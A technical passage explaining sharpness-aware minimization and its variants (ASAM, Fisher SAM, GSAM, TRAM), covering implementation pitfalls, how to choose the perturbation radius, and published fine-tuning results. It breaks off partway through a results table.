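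- Use the real radius. The stored weights should have moved by a distance of $\rho$, and the loss on the batch should have risen by roughly $\rho\|g\|$. In the bowl the rise is 0.169, against a predicted 0.158.

**Weights not restored.** If the base optimiser starts from the perturbed weights, the step in the bowl ends at $(0.174,\,0.965)$, making less progress than even plain descent. The problem worsens during training because the climb keeps its length while the descent shrinks. Once the gradient is shorter than $\rho/\eta$, which is 1 in the example, each SGD step moves uphill overall, and the training loss stalls early or starts to rise. Subtracting the perturbation instead of copying back the saved weights causes a milder version of this fault, because rounding errors build up over thousands of steps.

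Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. If the random state differs between the two passes, the first pass computes the perturbation for one network and the second computes the update for another. Drawing a fresh batch for the second pass has a similar effect. Si and Yun analyse independent batches as a separate variant, but the practical algorithm uses the same batch twice. With either mismatch, the loss rises by less than $\rho\|g\|$, or even falls, and the two passes give different gradients when the radius is set to zero. In networks with batch normalisation, the second pass also updates the running statistics using perturbed weights. Evaluation scores then drop even though training looks normal. Foret and colleagues froze those statistics when fine-tuning.

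**Perturbing after clipping.** Many recipes clip gradients, shortening any above a set length. Clipping belongs after the second pass, on `g_sam`. Clipping the whole gradient before the ascent step is harmless if the code then divides by the clipped gradient's length, because the direction is unchanged. If the code divides by the length from before clipping, the perturbation is too short, but only on batches with large gradients. Clipping each entry separately changes the direction. For example, a limit of 1 turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,1)$, which puts half of the perturbation's squared length on the shallow weight. Measuring the perturbation's length and its angle to the unclipped gradient reveals both faults.

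**Mishandled gradient accumulation.** When a batch does not fit in memory, training code processes it in pieces and sums their gradients in a buffer. If the code does not clear the buffer between SAM's two passes, the base optimiser receives $g+g_{\text{SAM}}$, or $(6.47,\,2.02)$ in the example. This gradient has the direction SAM would give at half the radius. With SGD, the steps also roughly double in size. AdamW largely cancels the doubling, so the loss curve looks normal. A subtler bug is to compute the perturbation for a later piece from a buffer that already holds SAM gradients from earlier ones.

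There are two correct ways to compute a SAM update when the batch is split into pieces. The first finishes both passes for each piece and adds only the SAM gradients together, so each piece gets its own perturbation. The second runs the first pass over all the pieces, perturbs the weights once, and runs the second pass over the same pieces. The two methods have different $m$, so a paper or a log should record which one the code used. The same applies to training on several devices, where software that automatically averages gradients after every pass will make the devices share a perturbation without warning.

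**Rounding in low precision.** A radius of 0.05 spread over 100 million weights moves a typical weight by about 0.000005. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding the perturbation to a weight of that size and rounding usually returns the original weight. Only unusually large entries of the perturbation have any effect, the two gradients are nearly equal, and SAM behaves like the base optimiser with twice the computation. Storing the weights in 32 bits preserves the perturbation, but mixed-precision training can still lose it by rounding the weights to 16 bits before using them. At these sizes, about one weight in 25 would then move to the next representable value, and the rest would not change. The average change is correct, but the rounding noise has a norm several times that of the perturbation. Comparing the two gradients on one batch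 with those from a full 32-bit calculation shows how much of the intended change remains.

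## Choosing the size and shape of the perturbation

Even with a correct implementation, the user must choose how far the ascent step moves the weights and how to measure that distance. Foret and colleagues used Euclidean length over all the weights, so the radius $\rho$ was SAM's only new setting, and they found 0.05 a good default for image models. Some language models need a different value. Euclidean length also ignores the size of the weights, which brings back the rescaling problem.

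### What the radius trades off

For the loss $L=\tfrac12(10a^2+b^2)$, the gradient at $(0.3,\,1)$ has length 3.16, so the linear approximation predicts that an ascent step of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $3.16\rho$.

| Radius | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise | Change in the gradient, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0158 | 0.0159 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.169 | 15% |
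| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.72 | 150% |

With a radius of 0.005, the SAM gradient is almost the ordinary one, so a run takes twice the compute of ordinary training and reaches nearly the same weights. With a radius of 0.5, the slope at the starting point no longer describes the loss at the perturbed point. This matters less in a quadratic bowl, where the gradient points uphill at any distance, but in a network the gradient at a distant point may have little to do with the loss near the current weights. A large radius also keeps the weights further from any minimum, so the training loss stalls at a higher level.

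Whether a radius is large depends on the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, ran SAM with a radius of 0.05 on the loss $|w_1\max(0,w_2)-0.04|$ from two starting points, $(0.2,\,0.05)$ and $(0.3,\,0.033)$. Although the two points give practically the same function, SAM reached the minimum only from the first. From the second, the ascent step lowers $w_2$ by 0.0497, to below zero, where the ReLU is off and the gradient vanishes. The descent step uses that gradient, so it is also zero and the weights never move.

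Held-out performance is a safer guide to choosing the radius than the flatness of the resulting model. In the radius sweep reported in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), larger values mostly led to sharper minima than ordinary training did, often with a smaller generalisation gap. The largest radius, 0.5, gave the sharpest models but not the best ones. In one case, a radius of 0.0025 gave a model that was both flatter and better than the baseline, but sharper models trained with larger radii generally performed better still. These results conflict with the drop in curvature that Foret and colleagues measured, so the effect of SAM on final sharpness seems to vary with the setting.

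### Searching for a radius

Foret and colleagues tried radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and compared them on a held-out tenth of the training data. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, tried six values from 0.02 to 0.3 on T5, a family of pretrained text-to-text models. They searched only once, on the SuperGLUE collection of language-understanding tasks, and reused the results for their other English tasks. Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*, first tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ordinary training, then held both fixed while varying the radius.

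A reasonable procedure for fine-tuning combines these:

1. Tune the base optimiser without SAM and keep its settings.
2. At the pretrained checkpoint, run only the two gradient passes on a few batches for each candidate radius. Record the rise in loss and the angle between the two gradients. This takes minutes and rules out hopeless values.
3. Train with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15, using the same seeds as the baseline, and compare scores on examples held out from the training set.
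4. If the best value is at either end, try another one about three times further out. A finer grid is rarely worth the cost, because differences between seeds will hide the differences between neighbouring radii.
5. Use the test set once, for the chosen radius.

If the radius $\rho$ is too small, the gradients at the original and perturbed weights are nearly the same, the training loss follows the baseline's, and the scores differ from the baseline's by no more than the spread between seeds. Rounding in low precision has the same symptoms, so it is worth checking for rounding before raising $\rho$.

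If the radius is too large, the first sign is a loss after the ascent step that is far from the predicted $L+\rho\|g\|$. Training loss then spikes or levels off well above the baseline's, and held-out scores get worse. If training loss is a little higher but held-out scores are better, SAM is working. For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after the ascent step stayed above 0.9 throughout their training of a vision transformer from scratch.

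These are SAM radii from published experiments, including those used for the SAM baselines in *Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022).

| Work | Model and task | Starting weights | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | Residual networks, ImageNet | Random | 0.05 |
| Foret and colleagues | Image models, smaller image datasets | Pretrained | 0.05 |
| Bahri and colleagues | T5 Small, English language tasks | Pretrained | 0.05 |
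| Bahri and colleagues | T5 Base, Large and XL, same tasks | Pretrained | 0.15 |
| Bahri and colleagues | mT5 Small, Base and Large, multilingual question answering | Pretrained | 0.02 |
| Bahri and colleagues | mT5 XL, same task | Pretrained | 0.05 |
| Kim and colleagues | ViT-B/16, three image datasets | Pretrained | 0.05 |
| Kim and colleagues | DeiT-B, three more passes over ImageNet | Pretrained | 0.05 |
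| Kwon and colleagues | Transformer, German–English translation | Random | 0.1 |
| Chen and Zhou | A convolutional network, image datasets | Random | 0.15–0.20 |

The values for mT5, the multilingual version of T5, came from a search over just 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once, so their results don't reliably show whether 0.1 or 0.15 is better. The gap between 0.02 for mT5 Base and 0.15 for T5 Base is too wide to dismiss as variation between runs. Model size doesn't explain it, but the two models were also tested on different tasks.

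A published radius also depends on details that papers don't always report with it. One is the number of examples used to compute each perturbation, which was about a quarter of the batch for Bahri and colleagues. Another is the number of ascent steps. Chen and Zhou split the radius among the steps, so the step lengths add up to at most $\rho$. The scale of the loss doesn't matter, because SAM divides the gradient by its norm.

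### Why a radius does not carry over between model sizes

Part of the reason is that a perturbation of a given length, spread evenly, moves each weight less in a larger model. T5 Small has 77 million weights and T5 XL has 3 billion, so a perturbation of length 0.05 moves each weight by about 0.0000057 in the small model and 0.0000009 in the large one. Even at length 0.15, the large model's weights move about half as far as the small model's do at 0.05.

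The division among layers causes a deeper problem, which Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *µP2*, worked out for networks of increasing width, meaning the number $n$ of units in each hidden layer. They start from µP (maximal update parametrisation), a scheme that sets initial weights and learning rates layer by layer so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one. Its output weights have size about $1/n$. The argument, in outline, goes as follows:

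- The output layer's gradient is the error times the $n$ activations feeding into it, so its length grows like $\sqrt n$.
- A hidden layer's gradient passes back through the small output weights, and its length stays roughly constant.
- SAM divides both by the length of the whole gradient, about $\sqrt n$. The output layer gets nearly all of the perturbation, and each hidden layer gets about $\rho/\sqrt n$.
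- The output layer's perturbation points along the activations, so it changes the model's output by about $\rho\sqrt n$.

With a fixed radius, the change in the output therefore grows without limit as the network widens. Shrinking the radius to $\rho/\sqrt n$ prevents this, but leaves each hidden layer with a perturbation of about $\rho/n$, which has no effect in a wide network. Haas and colleagues proved that no other power of the width helps, because training becomes unstable if the radius shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and SAM turns into plain SGD if it shrinks faster.

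In a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, applying SAM to the output layer alone produced practically the same training run as full SAM, even at moderate widths. So in a wide enough network, any gain from standard SAM comes mainly from the last layer, however carefully someone tunes the radius.

Their remedy gives each layer its own scaling. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the perturbation's spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch a vector, should grow in proportion to

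$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}.$$

For a square hidden layer this is constant, and for the output layer it falls as $1/\sqrt n$. µP's weight updates follow the same rule. With this change, the best pair of learning rate and radius stayed the same from width 256 to width 4096, so a user could tune both on the small network. With a single global radius, the best pair changed with width, and SAM did not consistently beat SGD.

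Haas and colleagues showed this for networks trained from scratch, including residual networks and vision transformers. The proofs assume random initial weights and a fixed number of steps. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually doesn't use µP learning rates, so the exact powers of $n$ may not hold. Bahri and colleagues used the same radius from T5 Base to T5 XL, which is twelve times larger, and SAM improved the overall benchmark scores at each size.

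A single layer can dominate the perturbation if its gradient norm is much larger than those of the other layers, and a newly added classification head could easily be such a layer. Logging each layer's share of the perturbation on a few batches will show whether this happens. If one layer accounts for nearly all of the perturbation, separate radii for the layers are worth trying.

### Scaling the perturbation to each weight

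Adaptive SAM (ASAM), the method of Kwon and colleagues, measures each weight's move relative to its size. Let $T$ be the diagonal matrix with the absolute values $|w_1|,\dots,|w_k|$ on its diagonal. ASAM replaces the limit $\|\epsilon\|\le\rho$ with

$$\|T^{-1}\epsilon\|=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\epsilon_i}{|w_i|}\right)^2}\le\rho .$$

The solution takes a change of variables. Write $\epsilon=Tu$, so that the limit becomes $\|u\|\le\rho$ and the linear rise in loss becomes $g^\top Tu=(Tg)^\top u$. As in ordinary SAM, the best $u$ has full length and points along the vector it multiplies, $Tg$. Converting back gives

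$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{ASAM}}=\rho\,\frac{T^2g}{\|Tg\|}.$$

Take weights $(10,\,0.1)$ with equal gradients and $\rho=0.05$:

| | Weight of 10 | Weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM's move | 0.035 (0.35% of the weight) | 0.035 (35%) |
| ASAM's move | 0.5 (5%) | 0.00005 (0.05%) |

ASAM caps the total relative change in the weights and distributes it to raise the loss fastest. The percentage change therefore varies from weight to weight, and when gradients are equal, it is greater for larger weights.

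Rescaling also changes the gradients, which is why ASAM helps with the rescaling paradox of Dinh and colleagues. In the network with output $ab$ and target 1, the gradient is proportional to $(b,\,a)$ when $ab$ is just above 1. At $a=b=1$, SAM with radius 0.05 moves both weights by 3.5%, and the output rises by 7%. At $a=10$, $b=0.1$, nearly all of the perturbation goes to $b$, and the output rises by 50%. ASAM moves both weights by 3.5% and raises the output by 7% at either point. Kwon and colleagues proved that, in general, the worst loss inside ASAM's region is the same before and after any rescaling of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged.

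ASAM corrects only for changes of scale, not for rotations, yet you can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the query and key matrices of an attention layer without changing the output. A weight of exactly zero would also get no perturbation, so Kwon and colleagues add a small constant, 0.01 in their image tests, to each $|w_i|$, which makes the invariance to scale approximate.

ASAM's radius is relative, so SAM's values don't apply. Kwon and colleagues suggest starting with a radius about ten times larger than SAM's. They used 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but chose 0.2 for the translation task after a search.

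The tests in the ASAM paper all trained models from scratch. On ImageNet, a residual network scored 75.79% with SGD, 76.39% with SAM and 76.63% with ASAM, but ASAM's gain over SAM is close to the variation between runs. In translation, SAM scored slightly below plain Adam on the test set (34.78 against 34.86 BLEU), and ASAM scored slightly above Adam (35.02).

When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on three image datasets, ASAM and SAM were never more than 0.03 percentage points apart. They used an ASAM radius of 0.1, well below the recommended range, so this is a weak test. The result still fits the earlier point that fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint keep similar layer scales, which leaves ASAM less to correct.

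### Measuring distance by predicted probabilities

A small weight is not necessarily sensitive. Kim and colleagues object that ASAM's scaling is ad hoc, and illustrate this with a model whose two parameters are the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. ASAM barely perturbs the mean when it is near zero, although zero has no special meaning for a mean. In their toy problem, ASAM and SAM both ended in a sharp minimum that their own method avoided.

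That method, Fisher SAM, limits how far the perturbation may change the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence averaged over inputs. This differs from limiting the distance between weights, because equal changes in a parameter can change a distribution by very different amounts. For example, shifting the mean of a normal distribution by 1 gives a KL divergence of 50 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.0006 if it is 30.

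For small perturbations the average KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\epsilon^\top F\epsilon$, where

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\nabla\log p(y|x,w)\,\nabla\log p(y|x,w)^\top\right]$$

is the Fisher information matrix, with $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. Absorbing the factor of one half into the radius, the limit becomes $\epsilon^\top F\epsilon\le\rho^2$. This region is an ellipsoid, long in the directions that hardly affect the predictions and short in those that affect them strongly. The substitution $u=F^{1/2}\epsilon$ turns it back into a ball, and the same steps as for ASAM give

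$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{Fisher}}=\rho\,\frac{F^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}}.$$

*Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) places Fisher SAM within Riemannian SAM, a general family in which the user can choose any local measure of distance.

The full matrix is too large to use for a real model, since it has one entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{16}$ entries for 100 million weights. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, which discards information about how weights act together. For example, take the output $ab$ at $a=b=1$, and assume unit Gaussian noise around the output, so that every entry of the Fisher matrix is 1. Raising $a$ by 0.1 and lowering $b$ by 0.1 only changes the output from 1 to 0.99, and the full matrix correctly gives a squared distance of zero. Raising both by 0.1 changes the output to 1.21, and the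 full matrix gives 0.04. The diagonal gives 0.02 in both cases. The diagonal version therefore lacks the full method's invariance to general changes of parametrisation.

Kim and colleagues also take a second shortcut, which loses more information. Computing the diagonal properly requires a separate gradient for every example, so they square the batch's average gradient instead. If two examples have gradients of $+1$ and $-1$ for some weight, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0, so changing the weight wrongly appears to have no effect. The shortcut also uses the correct labels rather than labels drawn from the model's predictions. Taken literally, the shortcut makes $F_{ii}=g_i^2$, so $F^{-1}g$ has entries $1/g_i$ and the perturbation is largest where the gradient is smallest. In the bowl, the shallow weight would move three times as far as the steep one.

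Kim and colleagues replace the inverse with $1/(1+\kappa g_i^2)$, usually with $\kappa=1$, and report that this works better than adding a constant to the diagonal. In a large model, this factor may have almost no effect. ViT-B/16, for example, has about 86 million weights. If its gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly across them, each $g_i^2$ is about $1/86{,}000{,}000$, so every factor is almost exactly 1 and Fisher SAM is practically the same as ordinary SAM with the same radius. The ellipsoid differs noticeably from a sphere only if some individual weights have gradients of around 1.

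This affects how to read the fine-tuning results, which are the main reason to consider Fisher SAM here. Fisher SAM beat SAM by 0.13 to 0.40 percentage points on the three image datasets. When DeiT-B was trained further on ImageNet, Fisher SAM reached 82.17% accuracy, against 81.99% for SAM and 81.97% for SGD. But Fisher SAM used a radius of 0.1 in the first test and 0.5 in the second, while SAM used 0.05 in both. The gains could come from the longer perturbation alone, which could be tested by running SAM at the same radius as Fisher SAM.

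Kim and colleagues did use a perturbation size of 0.1 for both SAM and Fisher SAM when training most of their networks from scratch on CIFAR-100. The largest wide residual network scored 85.60% with both methods, but six other networks scored 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points higher with Fisher SAM. The argument about gradient size does not explain those gains.

The diagonal version adds almost nothing to SAM's running time. Kim and colleagues abbreviate it FSAM, but papers on the Fisher mask, a different method that perturbs only selected weights, use the same abbreviation. AdamW already keeps running averages of squared gradients, which can serve as another diagonal, and some later methods use them to shape the perturbation.

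### Changing the radius or the objective during training

Minimising SAM's objective can still lead to a sharp minimum if the loss there is low enough. In the earlier example with two minima, this happens at any radius below about 0.0142. Zhuang and colleagues therefore propose also lowering the sharpness $S_\rho$, which they call the surrogate gap. At a radius of 0.01, the gap is 0.005 for the narrow minimum and 0.00005 for the wide one.

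Simply adding the gap to the objective causes trouble, because its gradient, $g_{\text{SAM}}-g$, can oppose the SAM gradient. Their method, GSAM, avoids the conflict by splitting the ordinary gradient into a part parallel to the SAM gradient and a part $g_\perp$ at right angles to it. The base optimiser then receives

$$g_{\text{GSAM}}=g_{\text{SAM}}-\alpha\,g_\perp .$$

Moving along $g_\perp$ leaves the worst nearby loss unchanged to first order and raises the loss at the current weights, so the gap between them shrinks. In the bowl, $g_\perp$ is $(-0.033,\,0.113)$. With $\alpha=0.4$, the gradient changes from $(3.474,\,1.016)$ to $(3.488,\,0.971)$, so the update descends slightly faster in the steep direction and slightly slower in the shallow one. Both gradients are already available, so this adds negligible computation.

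GSAM also ties the radius to the learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$\rho_t=\rho_{\min}+(\rho_{\max}-\rho_{\min})\,\frac{\eta_t-\eta_{\min}}{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}.$$

With the usual learning-rate schedule, this makes the radius warm up and then decay. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, the radius peaked at 0.6 and ended at 0.1. In theory, shrinking the radius removes the limit that a constant radius places on how closely training can converge.

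Zhuang and colleagues separated the two ingredients by training ViT-B/32 from scratch on ImageNet:

| | Constant radius | Scheduled radius |
|---|---|---|
| Without the $g_\perp$ step | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| With the $g_\perp$ step | 76.2 | 76.8 |

The schedule had no effect by itself. The full GSAM method gained one point over SAM here, much less than the 3.2 points in the main results, where SAM scored only 73.6%. GSAM also requires choosing $\alpha$, and the best value ranged from 0.005 to 1.0 across models.

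None of these experiments tested GSAM as a fine-tuning method. The paper's transfer experiments used plain SGD for fine-tuning and varied only the pretraining method. Across four image datasets, ViT-B/16 averaged 93.5% after pretraining with GSAM and 93.2% after pretraining with SAM, while the smaller ViT-S/16 averaged 92.6% with both. A constant radius is simpler for a short fine-tuning run, and there is little reason yet to use a varying one.

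Two proposals from 2026 set the radius from the loss surface instead of from how far training has progressed. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026), the user chooses how much the ascent step should raise the loss, and the method solves for the radius. A radius of $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\rho\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient, so a target rise of $s$ gives a radius of roughly $s/\|g\|$. A target of 0.05 gives a radius of 0.05 when the gradient has length 1, but a radius of 5 when it has length 0.01, as it may once a model fits its fine-tuning data. The method therefore caps the radius and reduces the target to zero over the last passes through the data.

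*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) adapts the radius to the curvature, on the grounds that a fixed radius may be too short to escape a very sharp basin and needlessly long in a flat region. Where the loss is both steep and sharply curved, the loss budget shortens the perturbation while the curvature rule lengthens it. Both rules set the radius from the loss, whereas TRAM, a method for fine-tuning language models, sets it from how much the model's outputs change.

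## Letting changes in the model's outputs set the radius

A perturbation of length 0.05 may barely change one model's predictions but greatly change another's. Fisher SAM accounts for this by adjusting the perturbation's shape, but the user still has to choose its size. In 2023, Sherborne, Saphra and colleagues proposed Trust Region Aware Minimization (TRAM), which measures how much the model's outputs change and uses that number as the radius. TRAM combines SAM with trust-region fine-tuning, an older way of keeping a model near its pretrained behaviour.

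### Trust-region fine-tuning

A trust region is a limit on how far the model's output probabilities may move during an update. The usual measure is KL divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible outputs is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. Raising the probability of one of two answers from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a divergence of 0.0002, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.90 gives 0.31.

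Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from 2015, lowers the loss subject to a limit on

$$d(w_{t-1},w_t)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x,w_{t-1})\,\|\,p(\cdot|x,w_t)\big)\Big],$$

the average divergence between the outputs before and after an update. In fine-tuning it is simpler to minimise $L+\lambda d$, which turns the limit into a penalty. The baseline that Sherborne and colleagues call TRPO does this with $\lambda=0.1$. Another of their baselines, MESA, compares the current outputs with those of a running average of past weights.

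A penalty on the change since the previous step limits the model's speed but not how far it travels, since thousands of small moves can add up to a large one. Comparing with the pretrained model limits the total distance, but it also limits learning. *PG-SFT* (2026) makes the cost explicit for a language model with pretrained output distribution $q_0$. Adding $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\|p)$ to the cross-entropy is the same, up to scale, as training towards a blended target:

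$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{correct token})+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,q_0 .$$

If the pretrained model gave a correct token probability 0.2, then with $\lambda=1$ that token's target is 0.6 instead of 1. The penalty weakens the fitting by the same proportion on every example, whether or not fitting that example could harm the model's other abilities.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared fixed and moving reference models directly. Their method stops training on a correct token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, usually 28%, above its value in a reference copy of the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights, on long mathematical solutions:

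| Reference copy | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.25 | 73.94 |
| Starting model, never updated | 13.02 | 76.46 |
| Updated every 4 steps | 22.50 | 72.08 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no limit | 22.08 | 54.42 |

The fixed reference kept the old ability but prevented most of the new learning, while the moving reference allowed the new learning and kept most of the old ability. In the same work, a KL penalty with weight 0.5 did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the average of seven benchmarks outside mathematics (57.4 against 57.9), so adding a penalty does not always protect a model.

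R3F, from Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, needs no reference copy. It adds random noise $z$ to the input, which for text means the vectors that represent the tokens, and penalises the change in the output:

$$L(w)+\lambda\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x+z)\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x+z)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

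This formula does not include the pretrained model. Aghajanyan and colleagues hoped that a model whose outputs vary smoothly with its inputs would disturb its pretrained representations less as it learned. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of sentences, froze it, and trained only a linear layer on top for each of six other language tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the least reusable representations, and R3F or a close variant gave the best ones on every task. Gains on unseen languages were smaller. A multilingual model averaged 80.9% over 15 languages after ordinary fine-tuning in English and 81.2% after fine-tuning in English with R3F.

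All these methods assume that a model whose outputs change little also keeps its abilities, but the evidence for this is mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts forgetting, the loss of pretrained abilities. In a wider set of models and datasets, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less. Both results concern divergence from the starting model, which TRPO and R3F do not measure.

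### Putting the divergence in place of the radius

TRAM starts from ASAM, which limits the perturbation relative to the size of each weight. Sherborne and colleagues built on ASAM because it did better than SAM in their preliminary runs. They replaced its limit $\|T^{-1}\epsilon\|\le\rho$ with $\|T^{-1}\epsilon\|\le d$, where $d$ is a measured divergence. Nothing else in the derivation changes, so the solution is the ASAM perturbation with $d$ in front:

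$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{TRAM}}=d\,\frac{T^2g}{\|Tg\|}.$$

One step runs in this order:

1. Draw a batch, compute the output probabilities at the current weights, and backpropagate to get the gradient $g$.
2. Run the batch forward once more, using either a reference copy of the model or noised inputs, and compute $d$ from the two sets of outputs.
3. Move the weights by $\hat\epsilon_{\text{TRAM}}$.
4. Run the same batch forward and backward at the perturbed weights.
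5. Restore the original weights and give the new gradient to the base optimiser.

There are four variants, which differ in how they measure the change in the outputs:

| Variant | Comparison | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-step | Current outputs with those at the last step's weights | 3 | 2 |
| Pretrained-model | Current outputs with those of the pretrained model | 3 | 2 |
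| Noised-input | Outputs on $x$ with outputs on $x+z$ | 3 | 2 |
| TRAM-Fisher | No single $d$: noised inputs determine the Fisher matrix | 2 | 2 |

TRAM-Fisher is Fisher SAM with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix computed on noised inputs, so it changes the perturbation's shape but doesn't use a divergence to set its length. The pass count for TRAM-Fisher comes from the paper and looks too low, because the algorithm as written needs the ordinary gradient on clean inputs as well as squared gradients on noised ones, which would take a third forward and backward pass.

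If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, as Aghajanyan and colleagues assume, an ordinary training step takes as much compute as 3 forward passes, an R3F step 4, a SAM step 6, and a step of any of the first three TRAM variants 7. The previous-step and pretrained-model variants also need memory for a second set of weights, but the noised-input variant does not.

### Using a divergence as a length

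The substitution is harder to justify than to write down, because the radius $\rho$ is a length in weight space while $d$ compares probabilities, and the two scale differently. For small weight changes, the KL divergence is roughly the quadratic form behind Fisher SAM, so doubling the change quadruples the divergence. The square root of the divergence would scale like a length. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2026) derives the same quadratic form for a family of divergences that includes KL, and a matching one for small changes to the input.

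In the previous-step variant, halving the learning rate roughly quarters the radius, so the perturbation shrinks much faster than the learning rate as training ends. In the noised-input variant, doubling the standard deviation of the noise roughly quadruples the radius. The noise level therefore controls the radius in much the same way as $\rho$ would, although Sherborne and colleagues count it as an advantage that TRAM has no $\rho$ to tune.

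The radius can also be tiny. A model that moves a probability from 0.60 to 0.61 in one step, which would be fast for fine-tuning, gets a radius of 0.0002. The ASAM baseline used 0.5. At a radius thousands of times smaller, the gradients before and after the ascent step should be almost identical, and TRAM becomes the base optimiser at more than twice the cost. On the first step the previous-step and pretrained-model variants have nothing to compare, since the reference and current weights are the same and $d$ is exactly zero. (If dropout is on, the two passes use different random masks, and $d$ then measures dropout noise.)

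The pretrained-model variant has the opposite problem. A three-way classifier with an untrained output layer initially gives each answer a probability of about a third. Once fine-tuning raises one answer's probability to 80%, the divergence from that starting point is 0.51, and at 90% it is 0.93. So $d$ can exceed ASAM's radius simply because the classifier has learned the task.

TRAM's claimed generalisation guarantee assumes $d\le\rho$. Sherborne and colleagues found that this held when they compared $d$ with the best $\rho$ for ASAM, but they didn't prove it. They note that a user could enforce it by capping $d$.

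Even with the cap, the guarantee doesn't carry over unchanged. In SAM-type bounds, including the one proved in *Agnostic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024), the complexity penalty grows as the radius shrinks, so it must be recomputed at $d$. If $d$ is a tenth of $\rho$, replacing $\rho$ with $d$ makes the ratio $\|w\|^2/\rho^2$ in the penalty a hundred times larger. The theorem also assumes a radius fixed in advance, whereas $d$ depends on the training batch. These problems matter little in practice because the bound is already too loose to be informative for models of this size.

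More fundamentally, TRAM doesn't enforce a trust region. TRPO and R3F penalise $d$, so their gradients push the outputs back together. TRAM only uses $d$ to scale the ascent step. When the model has drifted far, the perturbation gets longer, but nothing in the loss or the descent step pulls the model back. TRAM may still lead to smoother solutions, but calling it a constraint on the outputs is an overstatement.

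### Accuracy on images and unseen languages

The image experiments repeat the fine-tuning set-up from the Fisher SAM paper. They train ViT-base, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with SGD for 200 passes over each new dataset. The scores are accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 87.97 | 92.85 | 94.53 |
| SAM | 87.99 | 93.29 | 95.05 |
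| ASAM | 87.97 | 93.28 | 95.08 |
| Fisher SAM | 88.39 | 93.42 | 95.26 |
| TRAM, previous-step | 88.47 | 93.49 | 97.07 |
| TRAM, pretrained-model | 88.31 | 93.16 | 95.53 |
| TRAM, noised-input | 88.78 | 93.32 | 96.34 |
| TRAM-Fisher | 88.02 | 93.12 | 94.90 |

Only the gain on Flowers is large. On Cars, three of the four variants score below Fisher SAM, and the best one beats it by 0.07 points. The best variant also changes from dataset to dataset, and picking the best of four after seeing the scores makes a method look better than it is. The gaps between the baselines match those that Kim and colleagues published, so Sherborne and colleagues probably took the baseline scores from that paper. If so, some of the difference between the new variants and the baselines could come from differences in code.

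The language-transfer experiment is the best evidence for TRAM, because it has 20 seeds per method. Sherborne and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa Base, a multilingual model with 250 million weights, on 393,000 English sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested it on XNLI, which covers the same task in English and 14 other languages. They also measured sharpness, defined as the largest percentage rise in loss inside a small box around the weights, and compared the internal representations of the fine-tuned and pretrained models using a similarity score, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale.

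| Method | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, 14 unseen languages | Sharpness, English | Sharpness, unseen | Similarity to pretrained, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 83.9 | 72.9 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 0.44 |
| SAM | 84.8 | 73.7 | 1.43 | 3.32 | 0.42 |
| ASAM | 85.0 | 74.0 | 2.57 | 2.22 | 0.42 |
| Fisher SAM | 84.7 | 73.8 | 2.34 | 2.62 | 0.48 |
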